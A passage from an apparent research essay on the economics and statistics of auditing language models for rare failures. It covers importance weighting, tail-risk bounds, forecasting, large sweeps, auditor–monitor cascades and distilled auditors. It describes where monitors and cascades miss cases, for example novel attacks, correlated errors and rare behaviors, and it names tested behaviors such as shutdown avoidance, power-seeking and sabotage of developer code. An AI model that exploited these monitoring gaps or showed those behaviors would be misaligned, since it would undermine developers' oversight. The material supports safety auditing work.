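A failure may also go unnoticed if it appears only once in the sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. By the 3/p rule, that would rule out any kind that occurs in more than 0.0004% of conversations. They claimed to rule out only those above 0.003%, about seven times as high, because they assumed that their automated search would notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new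 kinds. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have had only a 7% chance of appearing in the sample.

### Why a hit rate is not a frequency

An auditor reduces these numbers by writing prompts that are more likely to cause the behavior. If one in 1,000 of its prompts works, compared with one in a million ordinary prompts, 3,000 attempts are enough and cost about $6. But that rate applies to the auditor's prompts, which real users may rarely write.

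Let r(x) be the chance that prompt x causes the behavior, Q(x) the probability that the auditor writes x, and P(x) the probability that a user does. The auditor's hit rate is the sum of Q(x) × r(x) over all prompts, while the frequency in ordinary use is the sum of P(x) × r(x). To estimate that frequency from the auditor's results, a researcher has to weight each success by P(x)/Q(x). The laboratory can compute Q(x) for a trained auditor or any other open model because it has the model's parameters. P(x) is harder to compute because nobody has an exact model of what users will type.

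The correction is easier on the reply side, where the target supplies the probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, add a vector to the target's internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely. They weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the unmodified target was to write it. Suppose the steered model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and those replies have an average weight of 0.0005. The true rate is then 0.2 × 0.0005, or one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it gives the risk for only one prompt, and the team found that innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude. Auditors therefore still need to try many wordings, which a small model can write cheaply.

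Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the problem of the unknown P(x) by defining their own distribution of prompts. A fixed rule turns random numbers into strings of tokens. The method keeps the prompts that produce the most severe replies, generates variations on them, raises the severity threshold and repeats. If three rounds each keep the worst 10%, and 30% of the last set reaches the target severity, the estimated probability of such a reply is 0.1³ × 0.3, or three in 10,000. In some cases, as few as 200 attempts were enough. They tested the method on excessively long and repetitive replies, and they present the results as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often real users would get such replies.

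Transluce's propensity bound, which Burzyński and colleagues used as a training reward, comes from the same family of methods. According to Transluce's description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it puts a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. A standard bound of this kind for one prompt x is

log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

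where s(y) is the judge's score for reply y, between 0 and 1, E_p averages over the target's replies, and E_q averages over replies from a second model that shows the behavior more readily. A low value on the right-hand side is no evidence of safety, because the second model may simply be a poor match. Nor does the bound cover how often anyone writes x. In Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the Transluce researcher says that these techniques find situations that elicit a behavior without showing how likely those situations are in the real world.

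Forecasting is another way to avoid three million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's chance of causing a behavior and track how the highest chance, h, grows with the number of prompts. They find that −log h tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes the behavior once in a million tries and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −log h has shrunk by a third, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should cause the behavior about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the forecast depends on the ten highest values in the small sample, and it assumes that later prompts come from the same source.

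A developer can estimate how often a behavior occurs better from its own conversation records than with a small auditor. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The rates predicted this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, although the worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. This method needs no auditor because users have already written the prompts. A small auditor is more useful for finding examples that are too rare to turn up in such a sample.

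In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) compromise by searching for categories of user query that cause failures and are broad enough to occur in real use. A developer could then count how many real queries fall into a category.

### Sweeps over many cases

Other sweeps are large because they test every combination of items from several lists. A laboratory that saves 200 versions of a model during training and tests each for 50 behaviors must run 10,000 tests. If each test uses 25 prompts and costs 5 to 8 cents, the sweep would cost $500 to $800. At $1 per test, it would cost $10,000, and the laboratory would pay again for the next model.

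Product configurations multiply faster. Jones and colleagues tested how 100,000 system prompts, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, affected a model's choices on questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues studied 12 features of a situation across 23 models and 11 test environments. If each feature had just two settings, covering every combination of features, models and environments would take more than a million runs. A statistical model can estimate each feature's effect from far fewer runs. Features relevant to a model's strategy affected behavior about as much as features that were not, so a sweep limited to the strategic features would miss much of what influences behavior.

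A large sweep does not always call for a small auditor. *PropensityBench* has 5,874 scenarios, and a well-funded laboratory might be willing to pay about $6,000 to run them all with an auditor that costs $1 per scenario. Long conversations are also hard for a small model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes real transcripts of coding agents, cuts them at the end of a turn and has an auditor continue them toward a chosen behavior. Testing 20 behaviors on 100 transcripts, with ten cuts in each, takes 20,000 audits, but a small model may be bad at following a long technical exchange and then writing convincingly as the same user.

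### Sending only some cases to the expensive auditor

A cascade runs a cheap auditor on every scenario and sends only some of them to a stronger, more expensive one. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 scenarios. A first pass at five cents each costs $500. If 5% then go to a $1 audit, that adds another $500, for a total of $1,000. Running the $1 audit on every scenario would cost $10,000.

The second auditor never examines the cases the first one missed, so if the first pass catches 60% of the true cases, the cascade can find at most 60%, however good the second auditor is. The table assumes that 100 scenarios contain a real problem and that the $1 audit recognizes 80% of the problems it examines.

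| | $1 audit of everything | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Problems found, out of 100 | 80 | 48 |
| Cost per problem found | $125 | $21 |

The cascade seems to be good value per problem found, but it misses 32 problems that the full audit finds. Finding those would cost an extra $9,000, or about $280 each. That is worth spending if one of them is a model sabotaging its developer's code, but not if they are all mild flattery.

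Almost all the measured cascades come from monitoring, where the behavior has already happened and the first stage only has to recognize it. In auditing, the first pass also has to elicit the behavior, so it is likely to miss more often. The savings in monitoring are well established. In *Exstill* (2026), a probe, which is a very cheap classifier that reads a model's internal activations, passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination does better than Flash alone at a small fraction of the cost. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed text patterns settle 74% of an agent's steps and a language model judges the rest, which cuts the cost by 74%.

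A security system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) is far more selective, sending its language model only 85 alerts from 422,509 events a day. Those calls cost 7 to 76 cents a day, depending on the model. Sending every event would cost roughly $340 to $3,800 a day at the same prices per call.

There is less evidence on what cascades miss. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) put a cheap gate in front of an auditor that reads records of agents' actions. In two simulated systems, the gate cut token use by 82% and 86%, and the auditor still caught every attack. But each system had only ten attacks, and catching all ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

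*Escalate or Close* (2026) tests the harder case, attacks of a kind the first stage was not trained on. One was path traversal, in which a web request tries to reach files outside the permitted folder. The strong model alone flagged 99% of these requests. The table shows the results when it received only the most suspicious traffic, roughly 20% of the total.

| First stage | Path traversal attacks flagged |
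|---|---|
| None (strong model sees everything) | 99% |
| Simple statistics of character or word sequences | 19% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| Hand-written rules, with no training on attacks | 97% |

The rules were unreliable for authentication bypasses, which are ways around a login. They gave 80% of these attacks a score of zero, and the cascade flagged only 29% of them. Padmakumar and colleagues found that trained auditors fail on behaviors unlike those in training, and the trained first stages failed in the same way. A small trained auditor is therefore a risky first pass when the sweep is meant to find something new.

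Passing more cases to the main model does not always make up for a poor first stage. In *WebOverlay* (2026), which looks for pop-ups on web pages, the cheap first stage ranked pages so badly that sending only half of them to the main model missed about a third of the true cases. The paper recommends running the main model on every page when missing a case matters.

A laboratory should measure how many problems the first pass misses before relying on it, but misses are also rare and therefore hard to measure. In the example above, the 9,500 scenarios that the first pass rejected include 40 problems. A $1 audit of 500 of these scenarios, chosen at random, would on average cover two problems and recognize one or two. Planting known problems in the sweep gives a better estimate for the same money, at least for problems like the planted ones.

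The two stages should also use models from different families. In the example, 60 of the 500 scenarios sent to the second stage are real problems, so 12% of the first auditor's flags are right. If the second auditor wrongly flags 2% of harmless scenarios and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 85% of its flags will be right. But *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two differently prompted copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second auditor repeated every mistake of the first, the share would stay at 12%.

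A frontier model can also be cheap enough for a first pass. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 screened a target model's responses for unexpected behavior, with 30 responses to each prompt. The reported cost was about 7 cents per prompt at half-price batch rates, because Opus read each set of responses once and held no conversation. A laboratory could have a small model write the prompts and a frontier model skim the responses.

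### A small model with only a prompt

The strongest alternative to a small trained auditor is the same small model without the training, which costs the same per rollout and has almost no fixed cost. Training is therefore worth its cost only if it raises the success rate enough.

If u and t are the success rates per prompt before and after training, and g is the cost of a rollout, each finding costs g/u without training and g/t with it. Training pays for itself after

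F/(g/u − g/t)

findings. The table uses F = $200 and g = 0.3 cents. The first two rows take their success rates from Padmakumar and colleagues, and the last two are illustrations.

| Success rate before and after training | Saving per finding | Findings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 33.9% → 85% (training goals) | 0.5 cents | 37,600 |
| 20.9% → 29.4% (held-out goals) | 0.4 cents | 48,200 |
| 1% → 40% | 29 cents | 684 |
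| 0.1% → 40% | $2.99 | 67 |

If the untrained model already succeeds one time in five, training it saves money only if the laboratory wants tens of thousands of examples. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, training saves money after 67 findings. A laboratory can find out which case applies by running the untrained model 1,000 times, which costs $3.

Jones and colleagues give some evidence that many cheap attempts can replace a few good ones. They compared how well two prompted models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could find the single most effective harmful query on budgets that bought 10 to 100 times as many queries from Haiku. The more frequent winner won only 54% of 223 comparisons. Forecasts based on up to 1,000 trial queries with each model identified the winner 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference was large. The budgets covered only the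 auditor, so adding the cost of the target's responses would favor Sonnet. However, the prompted Gemma model matched Claude as an auditor of small targets, which suggests that an open model may sometimes do as well without more attempts.

### Learning from a frontier auditor's transcripts

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, could in principle combine the frontier model's skill with the small model's price. Karvonen and colleagues come closest to testing this for auditing, although their investigators explain behavior instead of eliciting it. In one case, the open model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong return value for a short function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model, and when the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the error fell to one response in 30.

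Opus carried out 28,330 such investigations for about $26,000, or 90 cents each. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 22,000 of them to predict whether a given edit would change its own behavior. On investigations held out from training, it came within 0.03 of a newer Opus model on AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The skill also transferred to prompts from Petri, which were not in the training data. In a separate test, Qwen and Llama models learned to predict each other's behavior as well as their own, so a distilled auditor need not be a copy of its target.

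Training on the written explanations worked less well. The small model's explanations helped weak models predict the target's behavior but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. On this evidence, a small model can learn from frontier transcripts to answer a yes/no question about a case, which is what a first pass needs, but it is much less clear that it can learn to investigate.

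Distillation makes more sense when the transcripts already exist from earlier audits. A laboratory that bought $26,000 of transcripts only for training would save 95 cents per audit and need about 27,000 audits to recover the money. A cheaper teacher would also help. Karvonen and colleagues found that the open model Qwen3.5-397B completed successful investigations at less than a tenth of Opus's cost. Neither teacher would have supplied examples of very rare behavior, because the pipeline investigated only behaviors that occurred in at least 30% of responses.

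### Reasons other than price

Speed can determine which auditor to use when results have to arrive before the next step of training. In the security cascade above, a small model took 0.9 seconds per alert and Gemini 4 took 6.1. An agent like Anthropic's, which takes several hours per investigation, cannot keep up with a training run that saves a new version every hour unless many copies of the agent run at once.

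A developer may also want to keep an unreleased model's responses away from other companies, which it can do by running the auditor on its own machines. This matters most to developers and government institutes without a frontier model of their own. Any open model can be run this way, whether or not it has been trained for auditing.

Results are harder to repeat with a hosted auditor because its provider can change or withdraw the model. A difference between this year's results and last year's may then come from the auditor instead of the target. A laboratory that holds the weights can rerun the same auditor for as long as it likes, but to repeat an audit it must also keep everything the auditor reads the same. In the experiments by Slater and colleagues, the auditor called a tool that returned at most two sampled records of the target's earlier work at a time, so two runs could easily start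 from different evidence.

The judge needs the same care. Williams and colleagues froze their judges' instructions before they looked at the real rates. When OpenAI's judges had changed since an earlier model's release, the researchers recomputed that model's scores to make them comparable. Saving every response makes it possible to rescore without paying to query the target again.
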